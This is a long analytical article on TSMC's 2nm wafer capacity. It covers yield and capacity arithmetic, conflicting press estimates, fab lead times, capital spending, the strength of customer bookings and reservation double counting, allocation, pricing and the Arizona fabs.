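Foundries measure capacity in wafer starts per month. A fab's installed capacity is the number of blank wafers it can put into production each month with the machines it has. A wafer takes months to finish, so a fab that starts 20,000 wafers in March delivers them in the summer. Actual output is the number of wafers the fab finishes, which is lower than installed capacity because machines sit idle and some wafers are scrapped. Press reports often use "capacity" and "production" interchangeably. Planned capacity is what TSMC expects to have installed by a future date. Anyone who reserved 2nm wafers for 2028 was mostly reserving planned capacity, because TSMC had yet to install most of the machines.

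Output can fall well short of capacity. According to its 2023 and 2024 annual reports, TSMC had capacity across all its processes for more than 16 million wafers in 2023 and shipped 12 million. In 2024 it had capacity for nearly 17 million and shipped 12.9 million. In both years it shipped only about three quarters of its capacity. Most of the unused capacity was probably in older processes.

### From wafer starts to working chips

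A wafer goes through the same kinds of machine many times, so a fab can start only as many wafers as its most heavily loaded group of machines can handle. Suppose a lithography machine, which prints the patterns, handles 150 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to print each wafer 20 times. In a 720-hour month it can support 150 × 0.8 × 720 / 20 = 4,320 wafer starts, so a fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafer starts a month would need 24 such machines. These numbers are illustrative, not TSMC's. If engineers kept the machines running 84% of the time, capacity would rise by 5% without any new construction, as long as the other machines could handle the extra wafers. TSMC calls gains like this "productivity", and they are its main source of extra wafers in the short term.

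The chip counts in the first section come from a standard formula. For a wafer of diameter d and a chip of area A, it is about

πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the chip's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete chips around the rim. A 300 mm wafer holds 707 − 67 = 640 chips of 100 square millimeters, or 88 − 24 = 64 chips of 800 square millimeters. With 0.1 flaws per square centimeter, the yield model from the first section gives about 579 good chips per wafer at the smaller size and about 29 at the larger.

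Reducing flaws can therefore increase a company's supply of large chips as much as a new fab would. If TSMC halved the flaws to 0.05 per square centimeter, a wafer would give about 43 good large chips instead of 29, an increase of almost half. The number of good small chips would rise by only 5%, and neither increase would change the count of wafer starts.

Yield figures in the press mean little without a chip size. Taiwan News reported during N2's pilot production that yield was nearing 70%. In the same model, a 70% yield implies eight times as many flaws per square centimeter on the small chip as on the large one.

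### How many 2nm wafers TSMC can start

Wafer counts for N2 come from press reports, which usually cite unnamed supply-chain sources, and the early counts varied widely. TweakTown's *TSMC's next-gen 2nm monthly production capacity to hit 80,000 wafers* (2025) expected 50,000 to 80,000 a month by the end of 2025, while Taiwan News gave 40,000. For 2026, TrendForce's *TSMC's 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) relayed a figure of 60,000 a month from four fabs, while Taiwan News expected nearly 100,000 from four fabs by the end of that year. The 2026 figures may be closer than they look, because a steady ramp from 40,000 to 100,000 averages 70,000 over the year.

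By the middle of 2026, most estimates of year-end capacity had settled between 90,000 and 100,000 wafers a month. In June, Borecraft put it near 90,000 but warned that some estimates were as high as 140,000. In August, TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) put the figure at nearly 100,000. TweakTown's *TSMC is ramping up 2nm production* (2026) also gave 100,000, up from 50,000–60,000 in the first half of the year.

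*TSMC's 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month. EETOP then made the ramp look much steeper by describing this plant, Fab 20, as going from 20,000 to 100,000 in four months, though it advised caution about the number. The 100,000 was almost certainly the estimate for all of TSMC's 2nm fabs together. If so, the expected increase was a little under twofold, not fivefold.

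TSMC itself has mostly given growth rates. According to 董, senior vice president Cliff Hou said at TSMC's 2026 technology symposium that five 2nm fabs would ramp up in the same year for the first time, two in Hsinchu and three in Kaohsiung. Borecraft calls them "phases", because TSMC builds its largest sites in stages that each work much like a separate fab. Hou also said that 2nm output in its first year would be 45% higher than 3nm output in 2023, and that 2nm capacity would grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028.

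| Figure for the N2 family | Whose figure | Given in |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000–100,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2026 | press and market estimates | mid-2026 |
| 120,000 by the end of 2026 | Economic Daily News's sources | September 2026 |
| five fab phases ramping in one year | TSMC | 2026 symposium |
| first-year output 45% above 3nm's | TSMC | 2026 symposium |
| capacity growth of 70% a year, 2026 to 2028 | TSMC | 2026 symposium |
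| annual capacity to more than double in 2027 | TSMC | October 2026 |
| 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter | TSMC | July 2026 |
| 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter | TSMC | October 2026 |

Like the tape-out comparison, the 45% figure is less impressive than it sounds because 3nm started with few customers. It also can't be used to confirm any of the press estimates, because it compares output over a whole year, while the estimates are for year-end capacity.

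Revenue offers a rough check on actual output. TSMC took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter, according to 张. In January, TSMC expected advanced packaging to bring in a low-teens percentage of its 2026 revenue, so wafers probably accounted for about $40 billion of the third-quarter total. 2nm made up 8% of wafer revenue, or about $3.2 billion. TrendForce relayed a 2nm price of up to $30,000 a wafer. At that price, TSMC would have sold about 36,000 2nm wafers a month in the third quarter, up from about 12,000 in the second.

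TSMC would have started most of the third-quarter wafers in the spring, when its capacity was 50,000–60,000 a month, according to TweakTown. That estimate may have been too high, or customers may have paid less than $30,000 a wafer, in which case TSMC sold more wafers than calculated. The line may also have run below its installed capacity, which is normal for a new line. The calculations are too rough to show which explanation is right, but they suggest that 2nm output tripled in one quarter.

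### A total that keeps growing

The capacity reported as "sold out through 2028" to four companies is still growing. At TSMC's growth rate of 70% a year, every 100 units of capacity in 2026 become 170 in 2027 and 289 in 2028. More than half of the three-year total of 559 units therefore falls in 2028, the year with the least certain bookings.

This growth rate is hard to convert into a number of wafers because it could apply to either of two starting points. If TSMC meant capacity at the end of each year, 100,000 wafer starts a month in December 2026 would grow to 289,000 in December 2028. If it meant capacity over the whole year, and 2026 averages about 70,000 a month, 2028 would average about 200,000. The lower result matches the forecast in the headline of Chen and Chen's *TSMC sees 2nm orders surge*, that 2nm-related capacity would reach 200,000 by 2028. The two results differ by nearly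 as much as all the 2nm capacity the press expected TSMC to have at the end of 2026.

The plan has also grown. When an analyst asked in July whether the 70% still held, Wei replied "now is bigger", according to TSMC's transcript. In October he said that the N2 family's annual capacity would more than double in 2027, according to 张. That could still fit the earlier plan, because capacity could double in 2027, grow about 45% in 2028 and average 70% growth a year. Wei's July answer is better evidence that the total for 2028 has risen, though he didn't say by how much.

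If capacity doubled in 2027 and grew another 70% in 2028, the three years would bring 100, 200 and 340 units. The total of 640 is 14% more than the original 559, so even if customers had reserved every unit of the original plan, another 81 would be available.

Something like this may explain the Economic Daily News report of September 28 that five customers had raised their 2nm reservations by 10–20%. According to 董, the newspaper also reported that TSMC was now aiming for 120,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, so the increases need not have reduced another customer's share. Earlier, Taiwan News had described 2nm as fully booked for 2026 while the process was still in pilot production, and TSMC evidently found more capacity for that year afterward.

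The additions may not be firm orders, and it isn't clear that they caused the expansion. TSMC would have had to order the machines for December 2026 long before September. Either customers had asked for the extra wafers much earlier, or TSMC had always planned to exceed the press estimates. Reservations made in the autumn are more likely to affect 2027 and 2028.

董 also presents Hou's symposium remarks as official confirmation of the faster expansion. Hou spoke months before the September report, so his remarks support the claims about the five fabs and the growth rates but can't confirm a later increase to 120,000. Wei's October statement is more useful because it came after that report.

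董's account must be wrong to say that the 120,000 would meet TSMC's 2027 target two years early, because December 2026 is at most one year before the end of 2027. 钛媒体's *台积电2nm芯片月产能到年底或达12万片*, a news flash from the same day, says TSMC would reach its 2027 level ahead of schedule but doesn't say by how much. 东方财富网's *台积电有望提前完成明年产能目标 美银料2纳米制程营收贡献升至11%* (2026), from October, says TSMC might reach it in 2026. That would be about a year early, so "two years" is probably a slip. Even one year may overstate the lead, because 董 gives the market's earlier forecast for 2027 as 110,000 to 140,000, and 120,000 is in the lower half of that range.

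The forecast for 2027 now looks too low. If capacity rises steadily from 40,000 to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages 70,000. To double that average in 2027 with another steady rise, TSMC would have to end the year at about 180,000, the same monthly capacity TechNode's report gave for 3nm at the end of 2026. If 2nm capacity instead reaches 120,000 by the end of 2026, TSMC would have to reach 200,000 by the end of 2027.

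### From land to finished wafers

A new fab needs land with permits and enough electricity and water. In TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said the company gives its newest process priority on land in Taiwan because manufacturing and research teams must work closely while production ramps up. Taiwan is small, so suitable sites are scarce. TSMC is closing two old fabs that use smaller wafers and plans to use the space to support its leading-edge business. Asked in January about electricity for data centers, Wei said he worried first about having enough in Taiwan for TSMC to expand.

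Builders then put up the fab's outer structure, called the shell, and fit out the cleanroom inside it. The cleanroom needs constantly filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, as well as very pure water and specialized gases. An analyst suggested in April that cleanroom space had become a constraint, and asked whether TSMC would build more in advance. This would make some sense, since the machines cost far more than the building and a foundry could wait to buy them until it was surer of demand. Wei answered that TSMC was bringing forward both the cleanrooms and the machines.

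Installing the machines takes many more months. Engineers have to connect and calibrate each one, then run trial wafers to show that the new line produces the same results as an existing one. This last step, called qualification, is slow because a complete trial takes as long as making a wafer, and a fault in a late step may mean starting again. Builders had finished TSMC's second Arizona fab by January 2026, and the company expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, at least a year and a half later.

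Because of these steps, Wei allows two to three years for a new fab, not counting the ramp. In January he told analysts that TSMC's 2026 spending would add "almost none" to that year's supply and "a little bit" to 2027's, and would mainly affect 2028 and 2029. Some of the capacity that customers had reportedly filled by March 2026 therefore depended on money TSMC had not yet spent. TSMC could still increase its 2028 supply by spending more in 2026, but spending after that would not add much.

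These lead times make some reports hard to believe. TechNode's *TSMC to expand 2nm capacity to 10 fabs* (November 2025) relayed a report that TSMC would add three 2nm fabs in Tainan, at about $9.3 billion each, and start mass production there by 2026, with a combined output of more than 100,000 wafers a month. Unless construction was already far advanced, TSMC could not have started production at these fabs within a year, let alone reached full output. The 100,000 figure may have been the forecast for all of TSMC's 2nm fabs. The two new Tainan fabs that Wei described in 2026 are for 3nm and are due to start volume production in 2027 and 2028.

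Before new fabs open, TSMC can get more wafers from the ones it has. It is converting 5nm machines to make 3nm wafers, and it moves work between its 7nm, 5nm and 3nm lines. Wei didn't list 2nm among the processes that can support one another, so it probably depends more on new machines and productivity gains.

TSMC can also change its capacity target for a process. Wei said in April that the company does not normally add capacity once a process has reached its target, but that it was making an exception for 3nm because of demand from AI. If 2nm follows the same pattern, customers will be able to book more 2nm capacity for years after the press first called it sold out.

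### Whether TSMC invested too little

In January 2026 the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* that the shortage was largely TSMC's own doing. The company sharply increased its capital spending in 2021, then kept it roughly flat, with cuts in 2023 and 2024. The big cloud companies, meanwhile, started spending far more on AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Thompson concluded that TSMC had not believed in the AI boom when the cloud companies did, and had become a "brake" on it.

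The spending totals TSMC gave in January support this history. They imply that it spent about $33 billion a year in 2021 and 2022 and about $30 billion a year in 2023 and 2024, before spending $40.9 billion in 2025. The timing also fits, because a fab that TSMC decided to build in 2023 would have been ready in 2025 or 2026, when customers were complaining that they couldn't get enough chips.

But TSMC had some reason for caution at the time, because in 2023 and 2024 it was shipping only about three quarters of what its fabs could make. That doesn't show it was right to be as cautious as it was. More 3nm capacity would still have been useful, since unused machines for older processes can't make the newest AI chips. An analyst on the January call thought TSMC had been short of supply for its AI customers since 2024.

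Thompson doesn't accuse TSMC of behaving irrationally. If TSMC builds too much, it has to pay for idle fabs. If it builds too little, it loses some profit, but cloud companies lose the revenue the missing chips would have earned them, which Thompson thinks could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

In a standard model from operations research, a company that has to choose its capacity before it knows demand does best to build until the probability of having enough is u/(u + o), where u is the cost of being one unit short and o is the cost of having one unit idle. If both cost TSMC $1, it should build enough to meet demand half the time. If each missing unit also costs its customers $4, the best choice for TSMC and its customers together is to have enough 5/6 of the time (about 83%). So TSMC can choose the best capacity for its own shareholders and still build too little for the industry.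 Customers could change this by agreeing to pay for capacity they don't use.

Wei answered that TSMC has to check whether the demand is real. He said in January that he was "very nervous" about spending $52–56 billion in a year, and that a careless decision would be "a big disaster". He had spent three or four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies they supply, and had looked into the cloud companies' finances. In July he added that he believed what each customer told him but not the sum of their forecasts, because it is a chief executive's job to be aggressive. Discounting the sum is sensible, since several chip designers may each be counting on winning the same cloud company's order. It also means TSMC deliberately plans for less than customers ask for, and some of the "shortage" is demand it doesn't expect to materialize.

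Thompson thought only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more. TSMC has been inconsistent about whether competition affects its plans. Wei told an analyst in April that the company plans capacity in response to customers' demand, not competitors. In July, asked much the same question, he said TSMC considers the competition every time and called it "number one". In October he said TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. The industry commentator Nenni (2026) also linked spending to competition in *TSMC to Elon Musk*, predicting in April that TSMC might exceed the top of its budget, depending on how well the market for other foundries developed.

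In April TSMC pointed toward the high end of the range, and in July it raised the 2026 budget above that range, to $60–64 billion. The midpoint is 52% more than TSMC spent in 2025, compared with the 32% increase that Thompson had found inadequate. Advanced processes account for 70–80% of the budget. Analysts expected a further increase in 2027. 张 cites forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, against an average of $75 billion.

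Wafer output will grow by less than spending. Wei said the budget rose mainly because of stronger demand, but he also said that TSMC was paying inflated prices for its machines. The larger 2026 budget does not disprove Thompson's account of why chips were scarce that year. TSMC had clearly underestimated demand. In January it expected 2026 revenue to grow by close to 30%, and by October it had raised that forecast to 44%, as Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

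Money may no longer be the main limit on how fast TSMC can expand. In July its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said the company did "not foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans, because it works with toolmakers well in advance. Wei was less definite on the same call, saying that TSMC sometimes had to spend more on whichever machines were holding it up and that testing equipment was in short supply. In October, according to 张's transcript, Huang again said that TSMC prepares early with its suppliers, but he acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight and did not repeat that he foresaw no bottlenecks.

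The two statements can both be true. A company that reserved its machines early can carry out its plan in a tight market, but it will struggle to go beyond it. An analyst on the July call noted that ASML, which makes the machines that print the finest patterns, had just announced an expansion for 2028, which is too late to add much to 2nm output before the end of that year.

TSMC spent $11.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third, so its spending fell in the quarter after it raised the budget. To reach even the bottom of the new range, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter, about 40% more than in the third. The drop may be ordinary timing, because large machines arrive and come due for payment at irregular intervals. But if TSMC misses the range, late deliveries will be one of the more likely reasons, and in that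 case some of the extra 2nm capacity would arrive later than customers expect.

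## What a booking commits the customer and TSMC to

TSMC starts paying for a 2nm wafer long before its customer does. Its 2026 spending will mainly add to supply in 2028 and 2029, but a customer on its usual terms pays only about six months before production starts. If demand for AI chips fell before the customer paid, TSMC would bear most of the loss, unless the customer had signed a more binding commitment than an ordinary booking.

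Culpium describes the usual process, citing unnamed sources. Each customer tells TSMC how many wafers it will need each quarter. TSMC divides its capacity and tells customers what they will get. Customers then have to pay, which fixes the production schedule. Making and packaging the chips takes another four to six months, so a customer has to decide what it needs up to a year before it receives anything. A customer in a hurry can ask for a "hot lot", but this costs a large premium and TSMC doesn't guarantee it.

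TSMC's US filings are consistent with this account. They have long warned investors that customers generally don't place purchase orders far in advance.

### From a conversation to an order

A "booking" could be any of the following, listed roughly from the weakest commitment to the strongest:

| Form of booking | What the customer provides | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap talks | a description of the products it plans | TSMC, if it builds capacity for them |
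| Rolling forecast | wafer numbers for each quarter, which it keeps updating | TSMC |
| Reserved allocation | acceptance of the share TSMC offers | mostly TSMC, until payment is due |
| Long-term agreement | a promise to buy a minimum over several years | both, depending on the penalty |
| Prepayment | money in advance | the customer, up to the amount it can't recover |
| Purchase order | an instruction to make particular wafers | mostly the customer, once production starts |

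A reserved allocation commits TSMC more than the customer, because TSMC may turn other companies away to keep its promise. The customer can cancel cheaply until production starts, though it might get worse treatment in the next shortage. After that, it normally owes for the work already done, because TSMC can't turn a half-finished Nvidia chip into an Apple one.

Long-term agreements vary most, because they depend on how willing the foundry is to enforce them. Culpium calculates that Nvidia spent $23.3 billion at TSMC in 2025 and Apple spent $20.7 billion. Together, the two companies accounted for about 36% of TSMC's revenue. TSMC could probably collect a penalty from either one, but it would have to weigh the money against years of future orders.

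Prepayments also differ in how strongly they commit the customer. TSMC's accounts from the last shortage include money that customers paid to retain capacity. If a foundry deducts such a deposit from later bills, the customer loses very little as long as it keeps buying, so the commitment is much weaker than with a deposit it can't recover.

On the terms Culpium describes, customers had paid for very little of the capacity that newspapers called sold out in March 2026. With payment due six months ahead, they would have paid for production until about the end of September. TSMC was also asking for formal requests for capacity as far ahead as the second quarter of 2027. If capacity grows 70% a year, as TSMC planned at the time, and each year's total is spread evenly over its months, customers would have paid for about 9% of the 2nm capacity between April 2026 and the end of 2028. Another 21%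 would fall within the period for formal requests, and the remaining 70% would come later.

The larger customers that book two to three years ahead may have firm contracts for some of that 70%, but Culpium didn't give the terms. Under the six-month rule, customers would have paid only through about June 2027 by early December 2026.

In its filings, Nvidia reported about $50 billion in obligations for inventory, supply and capacity at the end of October 2025, more than twice what it bought from TSMC in all of that year. The total includes obligations to other suppliers, such as memory makers. Nvidia also says it may be able to cancel, reschedule or adjust purchases before it places firm orders, sometimes at a cost. It would lose a lot of money if demand collapsed, but the total doesn't show how much is for 2nm wafers, or for 2028.

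### Whether a full order book means real demand

Many people took the March reports as evidence that demand for AI chips would stay strong through 2028. For that to follow, four things have to be true:

1. Customers really have reserved the capacity.
2. They would lose a significant amount by giving it up.
3. No two reservations are for the same final sale.
4. The final buyers can pay for the chips and will have somewhere to run them.

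There is good evidence that customers reserved capacity into early 2028, and weaker evidence after that. At any given time, the evidence that they would lose much by giving up capacity is good only for roughly the next six months. Double counting is harder to assess, because the total can be wrong even if every customer is honest.

Suppose TSMC can make 100 units of 2nm capacity in a year, and customers have reserved 60 of them for products that are sure to sell. A cloud company is planning a data center that needs another 20 units of AI chips. Two designers, A and B, are competing for the contract, and each reserves 20 units because it couldn't deliver without them. TSMC's capacity is now fully booked. The cloud company chooses A, so B no longer needs its 20 units, and the 100 units booked reflected real demand for only 80.

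If a unit is 1,000 wafers at $30,000 per wafer, B's reservation is worth $600 million. If B only gave a forecast, TSMC has to find another customer or leave machines idle. If B prepaid the full amount with no right to a refund, B takes the loss, and TSMC's revenue is the same as if the demand had been real. In practice, B would first try to use the wafers for another of its chips, which it can do until production starts.

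TSMC might also resell the capacity immediately, since other companies are waiting. A long queue can therefore hide a lot of double counting. On TSMC's July call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he assumed that demand for 3nm and newer processes was 30–50% above what the company could supply. Wei wouldn't give a number but called it "a very big gap". If TSMC can make 100 units and customers request 150, a third of the requests could disappear and the fabs would still be full. If customers request 130, 23% could disappear.

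Shortages also encourage customers to ask for more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 units in total, TSMC can supply 80, and it fills the same share of every request. A customer that expects to get 80% of its request will ask for a quarter more than it needs. If they all do so, requests rise to 125 and TSMC can fill only 64% of each one. When customers adjust for that, requests rise to 156, although they still need only 100. TSMC surely doesn't use such a simple rule, and asking for payment six months ahead should discourage the worst exaggeration.

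But even full payment is a weak test of demand when profit margins are high. Suppose a designer makes $5 of profit for every $1 it spends on wafers if the chips sell, and loses the $1 if they don't. The formula the previous section applied to TSMC's investment implies that the designer should order enough to meet demand 5/6 of the time. It should prepay for an extra wafer if the chance of selling the chips is above 1 in 6. A company that followed this rule would usually end up with more wafers than it needed, without any dishonesty or double counting.

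An analyst told Wei in July that some of TSMC's direct customers were financing or investing in the companies that use AI chips. Wei replied that TSMC itself didn't do this. If a chip designer funds the company that buys its chips, TSMC still has a real order, but that order is weaker evidence that the buyer could afford the chips on its own.

### The order cuts after the last shortage

The chip shortage of 2021 and 2022 is the most recent test of how well reservations predict demand. People had bought more computers, phones and game consoles during the pandemic, and carmakers that had cut their chip orders early in 2020 couldn't get the capacity back. Chip designers signed long-term agreements and paid deposits. In January 2022 Wei told investors that TSMC's capacity would stay tight throughout the year, but he didn't rule out an inventory correction, in which customers buy less while they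 use up the chips they have.

Sales of phones and PCs fell in mid-2022, and chip designers with too much stock cut their orders. In the quarter that ended in July, Nvidia took charges of about $1.3 billion, mostly for chips it no longer expected to sell and for purchases it had already committed to. TSMC cut its 2022 investment budget from at least $40 billion to about $36 billion. Its wafer shipments fell 22%, from 15.3 million in 2022 to 12 million in 2023.

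Contracts moved some of the loss to customers. In 2023, GlobalFoundries, a smaller American foundry, collected payments from customers that had bought less than their long-term agreements required. The payments offset some of the lost business but didn't create demand for the wafers.

Wei's January 2022 forecast was roughly right for the year it covered, and most of the damage to TSMC came the year after. This is a reason to trust TSMC's forecasts for the next few quarters more than anyone's forecast for 2028.

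AI chips may be less prone to this kind of correction than phone and PC chips were. In 2022 the surplus was spread among distributors and device makers worldwide, where a foundry could hardly see it. AI processors go to far fewer companies, which install them in very large data centers. But if a few cloud companies account for most of the orders, a cut by one or two would reduce several chip designers' bookings at once. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but said in July that he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then.

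### How TSMC checks what customers tell it

TSMC checks its customers' forecasts. Wei said on the same call that it estimates demand both "bottom-up" and "top-down". A bottom-up estimate adds up the wafers each customer wants for each product. A top-down estimate starts with the amount of computing that final buyers are likely to install and calculates how many wafers that would take. In the example above, the bottom-up total is 100 and the top-down total is 80, so comparing them would reveal that A and B were counting on the same contract.

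TSMC needs information from the cloud companies for its top-down estimate, and over 2026 it seems to have relied less on their word. In January, management said the main cloud customers had planned their electricity supply five or six years earlier, according to Statementdog's summary of the call, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. In July Wei said TSMC was checking the progress of AI data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, so that its chips wouldn't end up in storage. By October TSMC had sent its own teams to check construction and power supply in the United States, according to the transcript 张 published. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

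There is some reason to doubt that verdict. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), which summarizes an article in The Register, cites a June report that builders had started work on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. A delay doesn't cancel demand, but chips that arrive a year before the data center is ready still go into storage. Wei's prepared remarks included no figures on what the teams had found.

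The checks also work better for the near future. A team visiting Texas in 2026 can see whether a building due in 2027 has walls and a grid connection, but many of the data centers that would use wafers from late 2028 don't exist yet. For those wafers, TSMC still depends on the cloud companies' plans and its own view of how AI will develop.

TSMC gave its October assessment on a day when shares in Samsung, SK hynix, Tokyo Electron and Kioxia fell sharply, according to 박 (2026) in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Investors were worried about rising interest rates, calls to slow AI development, and whether AI companies could keep paying for so much infrastructure. TSMC said it had seen no sign of slowing demand. According to 박, the company had taken the cloud companies' finances and power supply into account and still estimated that demand exceeded supply.

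Other accounts of the call support this. *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (Chan, 2026) quoted Wei as saying demand was "still far above our capability today to supply". In June he had put it much more mildly, calling supply "a little bit tight", according to *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026).

It is less certain that TSMC expects an even worse shortage in 2027. 박 reported that TSMC expected this because customers' demand was still growing, but ServerNews reported that TSMC didn't directly answer questions about whether the wafer shortage would worsen that year. Perhaps 박 turned a vague answer into a forecast, or The Register wanted a plainer answer than TSMC gave.

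Supply could be tighter in 2027 even though TSMC plans to more than double its 2nm capacity that year. According to 박, TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage a year. For 2nm to become scarcer, demand for it would have to grow faster than its capacity. That would be a large increase, but it is possible while so many new designs are reaching production.

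Wei was more cautious about consumer products. He said on the October call that rising component prices were hurting price-sensitive markets and that TSMC had been "prudent" in planning for 2027. In January, according to Statementdog, management had thought expensive phones and PCs would suffer less from higher memory prices. The first 2nm phone chips go into expensive phones, so Apple's and Qualcomm's bookings may be safer than Wei's general warning suggests, though they are still more exposed to a weak consumer market than a booking for AI processors.

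TSMC was still defending its outlook in late November. The Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES reported that TSMC's Cliff Hou told a meeting that short-term swings hadn't changed the industry's growth. Taiwan's premier had called the meeting to support confidence in the economy, so Hou could hardly have said anything very different.

TSMC's spending is better evidence of what it believes, because it loses the money if it is wrong. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that TSMC plans to invest at least $60 billion in 2026, and that on December 4 it added $100 billion to the $265 billion it had already pledged to invest in the United States. The pledge is a weaker commitment than the annual budget, and much like a customer's forecast. When TSMC announced an earlier $100 billion in July, Wei said he had no firm schedule and that the timing would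 depend on the market and on customers.

### Who gets the wafers

TSMC doesn't publish its rules for allocating capacity, but large customers and those that book early have an advantage. Chen's unnamed sources said Nvidia and Apple still dominated its advanced capacity in September, though even Nvidia reportedly couldn't get everything it wanted. The biggest customers may get less than they ask for, but they seem more likely than small ones to get any new capacity.

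A finished design also helps a customer get capacity. Chen's sources linked Amazon's extra 3nm capacity to an increase in the number of AI chips it had taped out. Favoring such customers makes sense for TSMC, because a company that has paid for a design and its masks is more likely to buy the wafers. It also means that TSMC can change an allocation after making it, so a customer with a large forecast and a late design may lose capacity to one whose chip is ready.

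Wei said in July that TSMC was also working with customers to balance supplies of CPUs, GPUs (the kind of AI processor Nvidia sells) and XPUs (AI chips designed for a particular company). AI servers need CPUs as well as AI processors, so giving every wafer to GPUs could leave customers with GPUs they can't use. The policy should help AMD, which makes both CPUs and GPUs, and it limits how much capacity Nvidia can take just by offering to buy more.

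Some of the demand for 2nm may have come from customers who would have been happy with 3nm but couldn't get it. Çıtak reported in March, without giving a source, that TSMC had stopped taking new 3nm projects and was steering customers toward 2nm. TSMC has since decided to add more 3nm capacity than it had planned, so some future projects may not need 2nm.

The same article made the most specific claim about any customer's share. It said Apple "is estimated" to hold more than half of early 2nm capacity for 2026 and 2027, but didn't say who made the estimate. The figure is plausible for 2026. TSMC sold about 36,000 2nm wafers a month in the third quarter, according to the revenue-based estimate in the previous section. Half of those would yield about 31 million phone-sized chips over the quarter, which is reasonable for a company preparing to launch new phones and computers.

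The claim is hard to believe for 2027. If 2nm capacity averages 70,000 wafers a month in 2026 and doubles in 2027, half of the 2027 total would be enough for about 490 million phone-sized chips. Apple sells roughly half that many iPhones a year, and many of them use older processors. Mac chips are larger and would use some of the remaining capacity, but probably not most of it. The estimate may have referred to the smaller 2027 capacity that people expected in early 2026. Even if Apple's share falls below half, Apple could still receive far more wafers than in 2026.

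### Why higher prices haven't ended the shortage

TSMC could shorten the queue by charging more. Çıtak reported that a 2nm wafer would cost more than $30,000, compared with about $20,000 for 3nm, and that TSMC planned to raise prices for its most advanced processes by 3–5% a year through at least 2029. Çıtak gave no source for these figures either. If the increases started in 2027, a $30,000 wafer would cost between $32,800 and $34,700 in 2029.

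Wei seemed to rule out increases in June, when he told shareholders that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). He may have meant that there would be no sudden jumps, which would still allow small annual increases. In July he said TSMC wouldn't suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive that. After the October call, other unnamed supply-chain sources said TSMC was becoming more open about its bargaining power (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). That makes some increase in 2027 more likely but doesn't confirm the 3–5%.

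A price increase of that size would hardly affect demand for AI chips. If a $30,000 wafer yields 29 working large AI processors, each contains about $1,030 worth of wafer, and a 5% increase adds $52 to a product that sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A phone chip contains about $52 worth of wafer, so the same increase adds $2.60. That matters more to phone makers with thin margins, but few would give up a chip they had spent years designing because of it.

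TSMC therefore has to ration its wafers by some means other than price, and each customer has a reason to make its needs look large and certain. Keeping prices down may win customers' loyalty, but it also makes their bookings a less reliable guide to how many wafers they will eventually want.

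## The Arizona fab that was reported sold before it was built

The factory in the Korea Herald's story is almost certainly the fourth fab at TSMC's site in Phoenix. The Herald said that construction had not started and that production would begin around 2030. The third fab roughly fits the date, but TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it was already building that fab. The company was still applying for permits for the fourth. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported in July that site preparation for the fourth fab had begun.

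The fourth fab's product is less clear. On its April 2025 earnings call, TSMC said the third and fourth fabs would both use N2 and A16, and the fifth and sixth would use more advanced processes. Chosun and PC Gamer disagreed about whether the fourth fab was for 2nm, but they may have been describing the same plan.

TSMC could still change that plan. N2 and A16 are similar enough that the company can probably wait to decide the split between them until it orders the machines. Switching to A14 would be a bigger step, but TSMC now lists A14 among the processes it eventually expects to run in Phoenix, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

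### The site, fab by fab

| Fab | Process | Latest known status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | N4 | in production | since late 2024 |
| Second | N3 | built, with machines going in | planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | N2 and A16 | under construction; machines due from September 2027 | planned by the end of the decade |
| Fourth | N2 and A16, on TSMC's 2025 plan | site preparation (July 2026) | around 2030, according to the Korea Herald |
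| Fifth | not announced | broke ground on December 4, 2026 | no date |

Only the first fab makes chips for sale. Apple says it will get more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, for iPhones, iPads, watches and other products. If they averaged 100 square millimeters, these chips would take about 14,000 wafers a month, but the real number is probably lower because watch chips are smaller. AMD has also tested and approved server processors made there. So two of the four companies on the Herald's list, Apple and AMD, already have experience with the site.

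According to Chen, the second fab's first machines will arrive in the last quarter of 2026, seven to eleven months before volume production is due. At the same pace, the third fab would start volume production between April and August 2028. N2 will be new to the site, so this is probably too optimistic, but it does suggest that "by the end of the decade" is a cautious target and that Arizona might add a few 2nm wafers to TSMC's supply before the end of 2028.

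AMD's plans also suggest an earlier start. The company intends to make its sixth-generation EPYC server processors on Arizona's 2nm process, and GeekRadar notes that this generation is already on sale. If the third fab opened only in 2030, the processors would be about four years old when AMD moved production there.

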